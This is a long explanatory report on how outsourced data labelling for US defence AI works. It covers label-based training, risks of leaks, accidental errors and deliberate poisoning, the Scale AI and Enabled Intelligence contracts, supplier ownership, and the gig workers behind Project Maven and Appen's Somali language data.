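# The security and integrity of outsourced data labelling for defense AI

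## What data labelling is and where security enters

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching to raw data the answer a machine-learning model should learn to give. For a satellite photograph, the answer might be a box around a vehicle and the word "truck". Some annotators are employees of a government or a firm, and others are gig workers who take small paid tasks online. Armed forces use the finished models to search drone video, satellite pictures, radio signals and documents, and they buy much of the labelling from commercial firms.

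Labelling was part of American military AI from early on. The Department of Defense's 2017 memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* began the US programme for finding objects in surveillance imagery with AI. The new team's first task was to "organize a data-labeling effort" and obtain algorithms. Labelling takes a lot of people. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, warned that machine learning "will cost you billets" (staff posts) because somebody has to label the data, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's AI chief says data labeling is key*.

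### How a model learns from labels

Developers train most of these models by supervised learning. They gather examples, attach the right answer, or label, to each and give them to a training program. The program runs the model on the examples, measures how far its predictions are from the labels with a formula called the loss function, and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce that distance. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. After training, the model predicts the answers for new, unlabelled data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to attacks on AI, calls these two periods the training stage and the deployment stage.

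Training looks for the settings θ that make the sum of L(f_θ(x), y) over all the examples as small as possible, where x is an image, f_θ(x) the model's guess, y the label and L the loss. The loss compares the guess only with the label, whether or not the label is correct. If an annotator has labelled a fuel tanker as a missile launcher, the model is penalised for answering "fuel tanker", and training pushes it towards the mistake.

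Developers keep some labelled data out of training so that they can test whether the model handles new cases. The data they hold back is the test set, and the data they train on is the training set. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024) gives the example of an official who trains a model on millions of pictures of cats and dogs, holds back a varied subset, shows the model that subset and counts its failures against the known answers, or "ground truth". Ground truth consists of labels that annotators assigned, so if they made the same mistake in both sets, a model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

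A test set also measures performance only on the kinds of data it contains. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) describes a version of MSTAR, a widely used collection of radar images of military vehicles, with 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. Both sets contain the same ten vehicle types, and the radar looked down at 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing, so the test includes very little that is new to the model. ATRNet-STAR, a collection covering 40 models of civilian vehicle, has more than one official way to split its images into training and test sets. One splits them at random. Another uses two simple scenes for training and three cluttered ones for testing, which is closer to what a deployed system would face.

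### What a label is in each kind of data

Annotators usually label satellite photographs by drawing a rectangle around each object and picking its class from a list. The list and the written rules for applying it make up the label schema. The objects can be very small. In *xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018), a public dataset from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) and the Pentagon's innovation unit, one pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a three-metre object is ten pixels long.

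Synthetic aperture radar images are harder to label than photographs because they are built from echoes and are often noisy and distorted. Only "a well-trained and experienced eye" can see the subtle differences between vehicles, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). In the MSTAR dataset, the vehicle sits in the middle of a small image, and the label is simply its type, such as T-72 tank or ZIL-131 truck. When annotators must also find the object, its blurred edges make the task harder. *M4-SAR* (2025) avoided this problem by labelling cloudless photographs of the same places and copying the boxes onto the matching radar images. Its six classes were objects that stay in place, such as bridges, airports and oil tanks. A missile launcher may move between the photograph and the radar pass, which would leave the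 copied box in the wrong place.

In drone video, labellers also have to draw a box around a vehicle in successive frames and record that the boxes hold the same vehicle. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *NGA announces $708M data labeling RFP* (2024) lists the tasks that Maven's algorithms learn from labels: detecting, tracking and classifying objects, and detecting patterns.

The label for a radio signal may record its modulation (the way the signal carries information), when it starts, how long it lasts and how fast it sends symbols. An annotator cannot see these properties the way they can see a truck in an image. *CSRD2025* (2025) argues that labelling may hold the field back more than collecting signals does. It also notes that radio has no widely available equivalent of the crowd platforms that split image or text labelling into small tasks for many remote workers. Engineers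 who transmit the signals themselves can avoid using annotators. The software in *CorteXforge* (2026), for example, takes every label directly from the transmission plan. This method does not work for signals intercepted from a foreign radar, because the engineers do not have the transmission plan.

The label for speech is normally a transcript, which may also mark the language and the speaker. A text label may be a category for a whole document or a mark on particular words. A typical military task is event extraction, in which annotators mark the words in a news report that name an event, such as an exercise or a strike, and the words that identify the participants and the location.

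Chatbots and other language models need another kind of label, a judgement about which of several answers is best. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Annotators rank a model's possible answers by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people ranked the same answers, the developers combine their rankings, for example by majority. The developers then use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score any answer. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, so the annotators' opinions influence answers that no annotator saw.

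Software sometimes replaces human annotators. Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, built a defence language model in South Korea with about 19,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Software wrote both answers in each pair, and the worse one was deliberately flawed, for example by being incomplete or subtly confusing a military term. The Pentagon chose people for at least one part of the work. DefenseScoop reported that defence insiders were to write model answers and judge them through layers of review for the tests that Scale AI contracted to build in 2024.

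### One satellite image, from order to model

Suppose the image is a photograph of a port and the job follows the rules of the xView project, the best public guide to how a labelling job runs.

The agency starts with the schema. Lam and colleagues began with a wide range of object types and cut it to 60 classes, most of them arranged as parent and child classes. "Truck" is a parent class with eight children, including "pickup truck", "utility truck" and "cargo truck". The rules tell annotators to draw each box tightly and parallel to the image edges, to skip an object if less than about a fifth of it is visible, and to box every object in a cluster separately. An annotator who is unsure of the child class uses the parent, so a doubtful cargo truck is labelled "truck".

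Next, when labelling is outsourced, the prime contractor (the firm that holds the contract with the agency) or a vendor working under it divides the work. The xView team laid a grid over its photographs and cut out squares, each covering one square kilometre and measuring roughly 3,000 pixels on a side. The small squares kept annotators focused on one area and let managers mark each area as finished for one type of object at a time.

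Annotators then draw and name the boxes. For xView, they all worked at a single facility, after training online and in person with examples of correct and incorrect labels. Each took one general category and looked for every instance of it, so different people might box the ships and the trucks in the port. They could message the dataset team with questions about the schema, such as what differentiates a facility from a building.

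Reviewers check the boxes. For xView, other annotators checked them first, then supervisors, then experts. Although the team managed this work closely, it still used a separate crowd platform, Tomnod, to repair the difficult squares.

Last, the labels go into a training set or a test set. xView put 59.2 per cent of its objects into training, 20.0 per cent into testing and 20.8 per cent into a validation set, which developers commonly use to tune a model before the final test. The team divided whole images rather than single objects, and because objects of one kind tend to appear together, it could not split every class evenly. The labels may then stay in use for a long time. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes plans for a common platform to manage labels, models and the models' detections. Other teams could then easily reuse labels, including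 bad ones.

A data-labelling vendor may supply the software, the annotators or both, and the risks differ accordingly. In 2017 the head of the Maven team, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, called the preparation of its data "inherently governmental" and said that analysts and engineers were cleaning it up. He also said that a "significant data-labeling company" would serve the department's unclassified and classified networks so that the government's own workforce could label data there, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

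### Three ways it can fail

Outsourced labelling can leak data or plans. Annotators must see data to label it, so every image square sent to a vendor exposes government data to people outside the government. The schema, or list of classes to label, is sensitive too. Maven's first schema had 38 classes, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State, and anyone who has such a list knows what the military wants to detect.

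Labels can also be wrong by accident, which engineers call label noise. xView's rules required annotators to box each building separately, but in tightly packed districts they sometimes drew one box around several. Lam and colleagues attributed this to human error and accepted it as typical of real data.

Someone can also mislabel data on purpose. This is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data or labels so that a model learns something false. Vassilev and colleagues assume that a poisoning attacker may control part of the training data, its labels, or both, and a dishonest annotator controls labels as part of the job.

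An adversary can also poison training data without an insider. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagine a US model that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles. The enemy paints red stars on the vehicles it expects US cameras to photograph, and the model learns that armoured vehicles have red stars, even if every image is labelled honestly. In wartime the enemy leaves the stars off, or paints them on civilian cars. The scenario is hypothetical, but analysts do commonly have too many images to verify each one.

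An accidental labelling error and an act of sabotage can look identical in the finished file, since either may be a launcher labelled "truck". If they can be told apart at all, it is by the pattern of errors, because honest mistakes cluster among objects that are hard to distinguish, while a saboteur chooses objects for their importance.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks differently, by whether they stop a system from working (availability), make it give the answers an attacker wants (integrity) or draw secrets out of it (privacy). This suits people who defend models but leaves out much of what a buyer of labels has to worry about. The guide excludes accidental flaws, and its privacy attacks extract secrets from a model already in use, whereas a labelling vendor can lose the images before any model exists. A buyer's remedy for one risk can also increase another. Showing each image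 to three annotators instead of one should catch more mistakes, but it gives three people the chance to leak the image.

### A running example: 200 launchers in a million objects

Suppose an agency orders a dataset of 1,000,000 labelled objects, of which 200 are mobile missile launchers and the rest are common things such as cars, trucks and buildings. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance is realistic. xView also has about a million objects, and buildings and small cars far outnumber every other class. Its makers guaranteed only that each of its three sets would have at least five examples of every class.

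The launchers are 0.02 per cent of the data, so a model that labels every launcher a truck and gets everything else right is 99.98 per cent accurate. It is also useless for finding launchers, which was probably the reason for the order. If the agency trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest, it has 160 launchers for training and 40 for testing, and each launcher in the test set moves the launcher detection rate by 2.5 percentage points. Someone who mislabels 20 launchers changes only one in 50,000 of all labels, but a tenth of the launcher labels.

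Two hundred correctly labelled examples may still be too few. In xView, the classes "pickup truck" and "hut/tent" each had more than a thousand examples, yet the detectors that Lam and colleagues trained in 2018 scored below 1 per cent on both.

### Why most of the evidence is American

The United States seems to publish more of the relevant material than other countries do. Anyone can read the Maven memo or download xView. The US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced MSTAR. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes a set of radio recordings that the Air Force has since released for a public competition. Researchers abroad also use public US material. Park and colleagues, whose team included engineers from the South Korean arms maker Hanwha Systems, drew their basic training text from 8,119 publicly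 available US defence documents. Because the public record is weighted towards the United States, it is a poor guide to where labelling problems are worst.

The American public record also has large gaps. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) announced the competition for Sequoia, its biggest labelling contract, in a few public paragraphs and posted the full request for proposals on a classified website. The contract went to Enabled Intelligence in September 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

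## The firms, the contracts and how concentrated the market is

Scale AI began supplying labels for Project Maven in 2020, before Enabled Intelligence won Sequoia. Scale, a San Francisco firm, mainly prepares training data for commercial AI developers. The two companies hold the largest Pentagon labelling contracts on the public record.

Most of the sums in news reports about these contracts are ceilings. A ceiling is the most an agency may spend, and the agency may end up ordering very little. Procurement records also list obligations, the sums the government has legally committed to pay. Obligations are a much better guide to spending, although payments may come later and an agency can cancel part of what it has committed.

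### Scale AI's contracts, 2020 to 2026

Scale signed its first defence contract in September 2020, with the Army Research Laboratory. HigherGov's *W911QX20C0051*, a commercial website's copy of the federal record, lists the announced price as $90.9 million for research on "high-quality annotated datasets". The Army initially obligated $16.5 million. By the contract's end in September 2024, the Army had obligated $105.6 million of a possible $110.2 million, or 96 per cent.

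Maven's name does not appear in that record. The connection comes from *Defense Contractor Scale AI Quietly Scrapped Deal With Chinese-Owned TikTok*, a Forbes investigation in which Jeans and Cai reported that Scale's first Pentagon contract was for Maven, which needed a new labelling vendor. They dated the contract to 2020 and said it promised about $100 million over four years. The year, value and length match the record.

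According to Jeans and Cai, the department had asked Scale to apply. One person who knew about the process said the government "held their hand" through it. A Pentagon spokesperson replied that the department follows the rules on contracting. The competition was formally open, but the Army received one bid. (HigherGov also lists 999 bids. This is evidently a placeholder, since the same number appears on a later Scale award that drew 11.)

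Labelling was probably most of the work, but the record does not show how much of the money went to it. The Pentagon's announcement is about annotated datasets, but the short description in the record is about developing and testing a machine-learning algorithm.

As the contract neared its end, NGA kept Scale on with a bridge contract, a short agreement that continues a service until a longer one is ready. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists it under 29 July 2024 as a one-year contract for Maven's data labels at a fixed price of $24 million. This is the closest published figure to a yearly price for Maven's labels, and it is near the average of about $27 million a year under the 2020 contract.

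Scale AI's best-known early award had little to do with labelling. In January 2022 the company announced its place on a blanket purchase agreement for AI test and evaluation, issued by the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center with a $249 million ceiling. The agreement covered tools and services for checking how well AI systems perform. It set the terms for any future orders but did not guarantee any.

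The centre, known as JAIC, made such agreements with 79 vendors, with a ceiling of up to $15 million for each award. Jeans and Cai called Scale's announcement misleading because it did not mention that 70 other companies were eligible for the same money. They found that Scale had received none of that money about two years later. In mid-2026, after the Pentagon had extended the ordering period to January 2027, HigherGov's *W52P1J22A0073* still showed 0 per cent of the ceiling used.

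In August 2025 the Army Research Laboratory gave Scale a second research contract, worth up to $99.5 million over five years. Scale AI (2025) said the Army could order image labelling, datasets for generative AI, model development, testing, Scale's software platforms and engineering support, but did not say how the money would be divided among them. HigherGov's *W911QX25DA011* shows $2.3 million obligated by 11 September, three weeks after the contract started, which was too early to tell how much the Army would order.

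The next agreement, in September 2025, came from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and had a ceiling of $100 million over five years. It was an "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from most of the usual federal purchasing rules. The first project was a $40.7 million commitment for "AI-ready data", according to Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon*. That phrase probably covers a good deal of labelling, but could also include collecting, cleaning and reformatting data.

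In May 2026 the office raised the ceiling to $500 million. Scale's head of defence, Harris (2026), wrote in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that demand had exceeded the original limit. She named parts of the Army, Navy and Marine Corps among the customers but gave no total for their orders. Bloomberg Law's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quoted Scale's public-sector head, Dan Tadross, as saying the Pentagon was "pushing the limits" of the first agreement.

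Only one of the agreement's four offerings, the Data Engine, includes labelling. It is a platform for building and testing image models and comes with labelled data from Scale's centre in St. Louis. The other three are a platform for adapting and running generative AI, a decision-support program called Donovan, and short engineering projects. A military office could use the agreement without buying any labels. Washington Technology's *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M* (2026) describes the agreement almost entirely as access to software.

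### Sequoia

NGA issued its request for Sequoia proposals in September 2024, two months after it announced Scale's bridge contract. Sequoia is an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which means the agency agrees terms with a supplier and then places orders as needs arise, up to the contract's ceiling. Every order under Sequoia goes to one firm, whereas some contracts of this kind have several holders who compete for each order.

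According to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the contract supports language processing, analytic models and the automation of business processes as well as Maven, and other parts of the Department of Defense can benefit from it. Labelling is the main purpose, but NGA also plans to use the contract to bring commercial AI into its analysts' daily work, so some of the money may go on software.

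The ceiling is $708.3 million over up to seven years. Washington Technology reports a three-year base period and one four-year option, which NGA can decline. If NGA spent the full amount evenly over seven years, it would spend about $101 million a year, roughly four times the $24 million price of the bridge year. If it kept spending at the bridge-year rate, it would spend $168 million in seven years, less than a quarter of the ceiling.

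The competition was open in principle, but the request was on a classified website, and a firm could not read it without a classified email address, according to HigherGov's *SEQUOIA (Formerly known as AI/ML Data Labeling)* (2024). Bidders also had to upload a notice of intent to compete to the site within 25 days of the request's release. The firms that went forward gave an oral presentation and later submitted a written proposal. A company without a facility clearance, the government's approval to hold classified work, had little chance of getting one in time.

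NGA chose Enabled Intelligence on 25 September 2025. The decision became public only in November, after a government shutdown, when Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025) reported that the company had beaten Scale AI. Enabled Intelligence opened in 2020 in Falls Church, Virginia, and specialises in labelling for classified systems. By October 2026 it had 150 employees in Virginia, according to Newsroom America's *Enabled Intelligence Expands Falls Church HQ to 30,000 Square Feet* (2026).

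Enabled Intelligence named BAE Systems, Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others" as partners in the work, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract*. BAE Systems and Vantor are also large NGA suppliers. In 2024 NGA gave BAE Systems a software contract with a $347 million ceiling, and gave Vantor, then called Maxar Intelligence, a contract of about $359 million to deliver commercial satellite imagery and related products. Vantor therefore both sells imagery to NGA and has a part in labelling for it. In August 2026 Enabled Intelligence added another labelling partner, the AI company Seekr, as reported by Edwards (2026) in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*.

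None of these reports describes how the partners divide the work. The prime contractor's present staff probably could not do $101 million worth a year, since that would be about $675,000 for each of 150 people. If orders ever approach the ceiling, the partners or their software will have to do much of the labelling, or Enabled Intelligence will have to grow considerably.

### Ceilings and actual spending

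The table sets the most that each agreement allows against the money that public sources show.

| Agreement | Most that agencies may spend | Money on the public record | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale, Army research contract, 2020 (Maven) | $110.2 million | $105.6 million obligated | Mostly labelled datasets; no published split |
| Scale and 78 other vendors, January 2022 | $249 million, shared | 0 per cent used by mid-2026 | Testing and evaluation |
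| Scale, NGA bridge contract, July 2024 | $24 million | $24 million fixed price | Labels for Maven |
| Scale, Army research contract, August 2025 | $99.5 million | $2.3 million obligated by September 2025 | Labelling, software and engineering; no published split |
| Scale, Pentagon AI office, September 2025 | $100 million, raised to $500 million in May 2026 | $40.7 million first project | Labelling within one of four offerings |
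| Enabled Intelligence, Sequoia, September 2025 | $708.3 million | No orders in NGA's announcements up to January 2026 | Mostly labelling |

Scale received about $130 million between 2020 and 2025 from contracts that were mainly for labelling: the 2020 contract and the bridge year. Adding all of the $40.7 million data project would raise the total to about $170 million. The ceilings on Scale's contracts in the table add up to about $983 million.

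Neither the contract ceilings nor the money on the public record gives a reliable measure of market share. Scale has 58 per cent of the combined ceilings and Enabled Intelligence 42 per cent, but Scale's share falls to 51 per cent without the shared agreement of 2022, from which it seems to have earned nothing. Counting only money on the public record would give Scale 100 per cent, because no Sequoia orders appear there.

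Shared ceilings are the most misleading figures when measuring the market by contract value. The 79 vendors on the 2022 agreement share a ceiling of $249 million, though Scale's announcement gave the impression that the full amount was Scale's. If every vendor claimed the full amount, the total would be $19.7 billion. The agreements also run for different lengths of time, and most cover software as well as labelling. A tally of prime contracts leaves out subcontractors, classified purchases and labelling by the government's own staff.

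Federal AI contracts normally have ceilings far above actual spending. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, which uses figures from the data company Leadership Connect, puts obligations at $7.2 billion and the potential value of contracts at $91.8 billion, or about eight cents committed for every potential dollar. Some of the gap will close as agencies place orders under new contracts, but the 2022 agreement shows that some may never close.

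Company statements about demand also need to be checked against orders. Scale announced in 2023 that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps would use Donovan for "critical use cases". Jeans and Cai reported that a colonel then told Scale's executives they had overstated the partnership, but the company stood by its announcement. Alexandr Wang, its chief executive at the time, said that more than 80 government organisations were using Donovan, but two of the reporters' sources said that most of this use was trials and pilots. Harris's statement that demand outgrew the $100 million ceiling may well be true, since the Pentagon did raise the ceiling, but it does not show how much the military has bought or how much of that was labels.

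### Dependence on one supplier

Maven has changed labellers before, each time replacing one main supplier with another. Gig workers on the crowd platform Figure Eight labelled some of its early images. Scale took over the work in 2020, and it then went to Enabled Intelligence under the Sequoia contract.

Sequoia has a single supplier, Enabled Intelligence, so NGA could not send the next order to another contract holder if the firm did poor work. NGA could instead buy from Scale through the Pentagon AI office's agreement, which is open to defence agencies, or hold a new competition. The last competition took a year from the request for proposals to the award, and NGA paid Scale $24 million for labels over much the same period. Sequoia also serves many programmes, so if Enabled Intelligence's workers misread a labelling rule, their errors could end up in several datasets.

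Changing supplier can be costly for reasons that do not appear in a contract. Economists call it lock-in when switching costs keep a buyer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, described how this can happen with labelling. Besides selling datasets, successful firms usually work with the customer while it trains its model and help build the systems that deliver the right data at the right time. The supplier learns a lot about the customer's models, and the customer comes to rely on the supplier's tools.

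Changing suppliers can make the labels inconsistent. Suppose the agency in the running example replaces its vendor halfway through, so that each firm labels 100 of the 200 launchers. The first firm's annotators label a launcher under camouflage netting "missile launcher", while the second firm's more cautiously use "truck". Both readings of the schema are reasonable, but the training data now contains conflicting labels for objects that look the same. The agency must either pay someone to reconcile the labels or accept a worse model. However, the new annotators may also notice mistakes that the old ones made habitually.

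Yet Scale lost the competition, even though it had labelled for Maven since 2020, held the bridge contract and was much larger than the winner. It also had a strong reason to compete, since Maven had supplied most of Scale's federal revenue as of 2023, according to Jeans and Cai. If NGA had been firmly locked in to Scale, Scale should have won. This is only one competition, but it is the best available evidence that an incumbent labeller can be beaten.

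The number of bidders also seems to have grown. The Army received one bid for Scale's 2020 contract and 11 for the 2025 research contract, although labelling was only part of the second. At least two firms competed for Sequoia.

The result is weaker evidence about the years between competitions. NGA's next natural chance to leave is the end of the three-year base period, around September 2028. If NGA takes up the four-year option, Enabled Intelligence could hold the work until about 2032. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, has promised an "open architecture", which usually means a customer can connect or replace parts from different makers. That would reduce lock-in if NGA can also take its labels, schema and annotation records to another firm in a usable form.

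Buyers elsewhere in the Pentagon can now order from Scale without a new competition. Harris presents this as one of the main attractions of the $500 million agreement, along with prices fixed in advance and a contribution from the AI office towards the cost. Scale AI also advertises a Pentagon marketplace, Tradewinds, where officials can buy products that have already passed a competitive assessment. These arrangements save months, but they also mean that a rival with better or cheaper labels may never get to bid for a particular job.

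The market is concentrated in two large suppliers, each with its own main channel, but the leading firm can still lose contracts. This is better for the Pentagon than having one supplier everywhere, though it gives less protection to a programme that has already tied its data and tools to one of the two.

The Pentagon is also a fairly small customer in this industry. Leading AI developers each spend roughly $1 billion a year on labelling and related data work, according to *Time* figures that Hovde cites. The bridge year for Maven cost $24 million. Scale's public government contracts brought in $90 million from 2020 to September 2023, while its total revenue was running at $750 million a year by late 2023. A firm in that position may put its commercial customers first when assigning its best people or choosing which tools to build. Enabled Intelligence depends more on government work, although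 it also sells to health care, finance and energy companies.

### Who owns the suppliers, and who else they work for

In June 2025 Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale for about $14 billion. Washington Technology reported that the shares carry no votes. Many people in the AI industry still saw the deal as close to a takeover, according to Hovde, and some customers began to doubt Scale's neutrality and look for other suppliers. Companies that build their own models do not want a labeller partly owned by a competitor to learn what they are working on.

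The Pentagon does not compete with Meta, but some companies that sell it AI do, and they may not want Scale to handle their data. If enough commercial customers left, Scale's defence business could also suffer. Meta's stake in Scale has not stopped the Pentagon from buying. The Army's research contract, the $100 million agreement and the increase to $500 million all came after the deal. Sequoia went to a rival three months after the deal, but neither Breaking Defense nor Washington Technology connected the decision with Meta when reporting the award.

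Scale's deal with TikTok raised a more direct security concern, because a Chinese company, ByteDance, owned the app. In the autumn of 2022 Wang agreed to a pilot, worth less than $1 million, to give TikTok's advertisers insights from data. Some of Scale's leaders objected that the firm could lose government work over it, Jeans and Cai reported, but Wang went ahead. Then Forbes revealed that ByteDance had planned to use the app to track the location of particular Americans. Scale ended the talks less than a month after the partnership began, and Wang said "no data or money was ever exchanged".

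The investigation shows how a labeller's commercial ambitions can conflict with its defence work. Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, told the reporters that a firm might make ten times as much from ByteDance as from the Department of Defense. The investigation describes no leak of military data, and the pilot did not involve any.

The same conflict has since spread to other data companies. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026), a New York Post report, cites a Forbes estimate that six leading Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year on American data firms, about 20 times the price of Maven's bridge year. King named Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as firms that reportedly worked for Chinese labs, and none of them responded to the newspaper. Representative Michael McCaul said that such firms should have to stop working for Chinese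 labs if they want government contracts. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party also found that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models.

Scale has taken McCaul's side. In December 2026, Max Fenkell wrote in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that the company has long refused to sell data to Chinese labs and has given up revenue as a result. Fenkell argued that every data supplier to the US military should serve only the United States and its allies and partners. Scale would gain from such a rule, since it would force some of its competitors to choose between customers. Scale's refusal to sell to Chinese labs does not strictly conflict with the TikTok pilot, which was for advertisers. But managers can change a voluntary policy, and in 2022 Scale's chief executive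 overrode colleagues who had warned about a Chinese-owned customer.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, wants the government to look at investors as well. Hovde, its policy director, wrote her white paper for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports. She argues that a foreign investor in an American labelling firm could gain access to valuable datasets and learn trade secrets from the AI developers who work with the firm. She also warns against relying on labelling companies controlled by a rival country, because those companies could withhold important data or poison it.

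Hovde's main proposal is that foreign investors in American labelling firms should have to notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency panel that can block foreign purchases or set conditions on them. Notification is often voluntary now. Requiring it for all labelling firms would need a rule change, but she thinks new guidance would probably be enough for firms whose data matters to national security or critical infrastructure. She also argues that the government should review such investments together, because a single purchase may seem harmless even when a series of them would reveal an attempt to dominate the market.

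The case for notification is that it would cost little and give the government a record it now lacks. The case against it is that labelling firms need capital, and that American developers benefit from foreign data and partners. Hovde accepts much of this second point and wants boundaries mainly against rival countries. Her paper describes what could happen but gives no example of a foreign investor stealing data through a labelling firm or using one to sabotage a model.

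In defence work, mandatory notification would add least where the data is most sensitive, because a firm that holds classified contracts has already had its foreign ownership reviewed as part of its facility clearance. Foreign ownership does not automatically disqualify a firm, since the US subsidiary of BAE Systems, a British company, works on Sequoia. Notification would matter more for firms that label unclassified military data or prepare data for commercial models that the military later buys.

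It would not have applied to Meta, which is American, or to TikTok, which was a customer. It also would not reveal where a firm's annotators are. Hovde gives the example of Sapien, a labelling company that began in Canada, has its headquarters in San Francisco and employs labellers around the world, particularly in China.

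## Who does the labelling, abroad and at home

Two kinds of workforce have labelled data for military AI. One is an open crowd of gig workers, many in low-wage countries, who seldom learn who the client is. The other is a closed group of vetted workers, usually US citizens, who work on a company's premises. Project Maven first used crowd workers, and its later contracts went to firms that keep a closed workforce for government data.

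One company may use labellers both abroad and at home. Scale AI owns Outlier and Remotasks, which recruit gig workers around the world, and runs a centre in St. Louis for government work. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, separates outsourcing firms, which employ or contract workers to deliver a service, from crowd platforms. SOMO linked Amazon to 18 data suppliers, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each. There may be several companies between an annotator and the client.

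Crowd workers are usually paid little and by the task, which rewards speed. Rojas's 2025 AFP report, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, describes a Venezuelan annotator in Colombia who works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. She could not name a former employer because she had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Experts earn far more. Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in fields such as biology or the Malay language. Scale told AFP that its rates match or beat the minimum wage wherever it operates. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes low wages, time pressure and inadequate training among data workers in the United States.

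### Figure Eight and Maven's early images

In October 2017, during Maven's first year, Google sent raw Maven images and labelling instructions to the crowd platform CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, according to emails that The Intercept obtained. Google had a contract to build Maven's software. The images were wide-area motion imagery, which repeatedly captures a large area so that analysts can follow what moves through it. Crowd workers marked buildings, trees and other objects, and engineers improved the guidelines over the following month as results came in. The Pentagon wanted its analysts to be able to click on a building and see the people and vehicles associated with it.

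Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role in September 2018. He said the workers had not known they were labelling for Google or the military, and that most customers choose to stay anonymous. Former workers also said that a task usually came with a reason, such as helping machines recognise a product, but without the customer's name.

After Google's employees found out about Maven, some resigned, many protested, and executives announced that they would not renew the contract. Pleskow knew of no similar discontent among Figure Eight's workers, but few of them could have known that their work was for Maven.

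The evidence for this case is good, since it comes from internal emails and an employee of the platform, but The Intercept did not report where the Maven annotators lived. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as in the United States. This does not show that people in Russia labelled American surveillance images, because crowd platforms commonly let a customer limit a task to certain countries, and Google may have done so. Google did not say whether the crowd kept working for Maven after 2017. It referred the question to Figure Eight, which did not reply.

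Figure Eight Federal has since hired on quite different terms. Its job advertisement, *Data Annotation Specialist*, offers full-time work on site in Arlington, Virginia, and requires US citizenship, a high school diploma and the ability to obtain a Secret clearance.

### Appen and the Somali recordings

Appen, founded in Sydney in 1996, sells speech and text data for training language software. It says it has a million workers who speak more than 500 languages. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, traced the company's defence work in an investigation that the Pulitzer Center republished as *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026).

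The reporters saw $17 million in contracts for language projects that US military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. Three subcontracts from 2015 to 2017 supplied language data for a "tactical language interpreter". One of them mentions the Rivet Joint, an American aircraft that intercepts communications and locates radars. Two other contracts mention Somali. Under one, Appen sold a database of transcribed Somali telephone conversations for building speech recognition. The other was for an Air Force research project on military uses of speech and audio technology.

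The reporters also found that Appen recruited Somali speakers in Kenya for its Somali work. Former managers said sanctions made it too difficult to recruit and pay people in Somalia. One of the workers, whom the reporters call Ismail, had left Somalia as a child and was living in Kakuma, a remote refugee camp. Between 2015 and 2018 he transcribed and translated short recordings, some from news reports or public meetings. The sound was often muffled, and Appen sent back transcripts that contained mistakes. He remembers the pay as good. He did not know who the client was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name.

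The Bureau could not connect Ismail's recordings to any military contract. It found no evidence that either Somali contract was related to the Rivet Joint, and it could not tell whether Appen's data was ever used to process intercepts from the aircraft or only to help test a system or train the crew. Appen did not answer its questions. Most of the military units that received freedom of information requests either did not respond or said they had no relevant records, and one sent 720 entirely blacked-out pages.

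The investigation's findings therefore do not fully support its headline. Appen held Somali contracts with the military and employed Somali gig workers in Kenya, and the dates are compatible, but the company also sold language data to technology firms. The reporters say only that Ismail may have unknowingly helped the US military.

Appen built up a catalogue of datasets and sold them on, so an annotator could work on a recording for a harmless commercial purpose and the recording could go to a military customer years later. Even Appen's managers often could not have explained a project. All nine managers the reporters interviewed said the company closely guarded the details of its defence work. One who ran Somali teams said that a project made him feel "part of a war somewhere" and that he could not get further answers.

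### Annotators who suspected something

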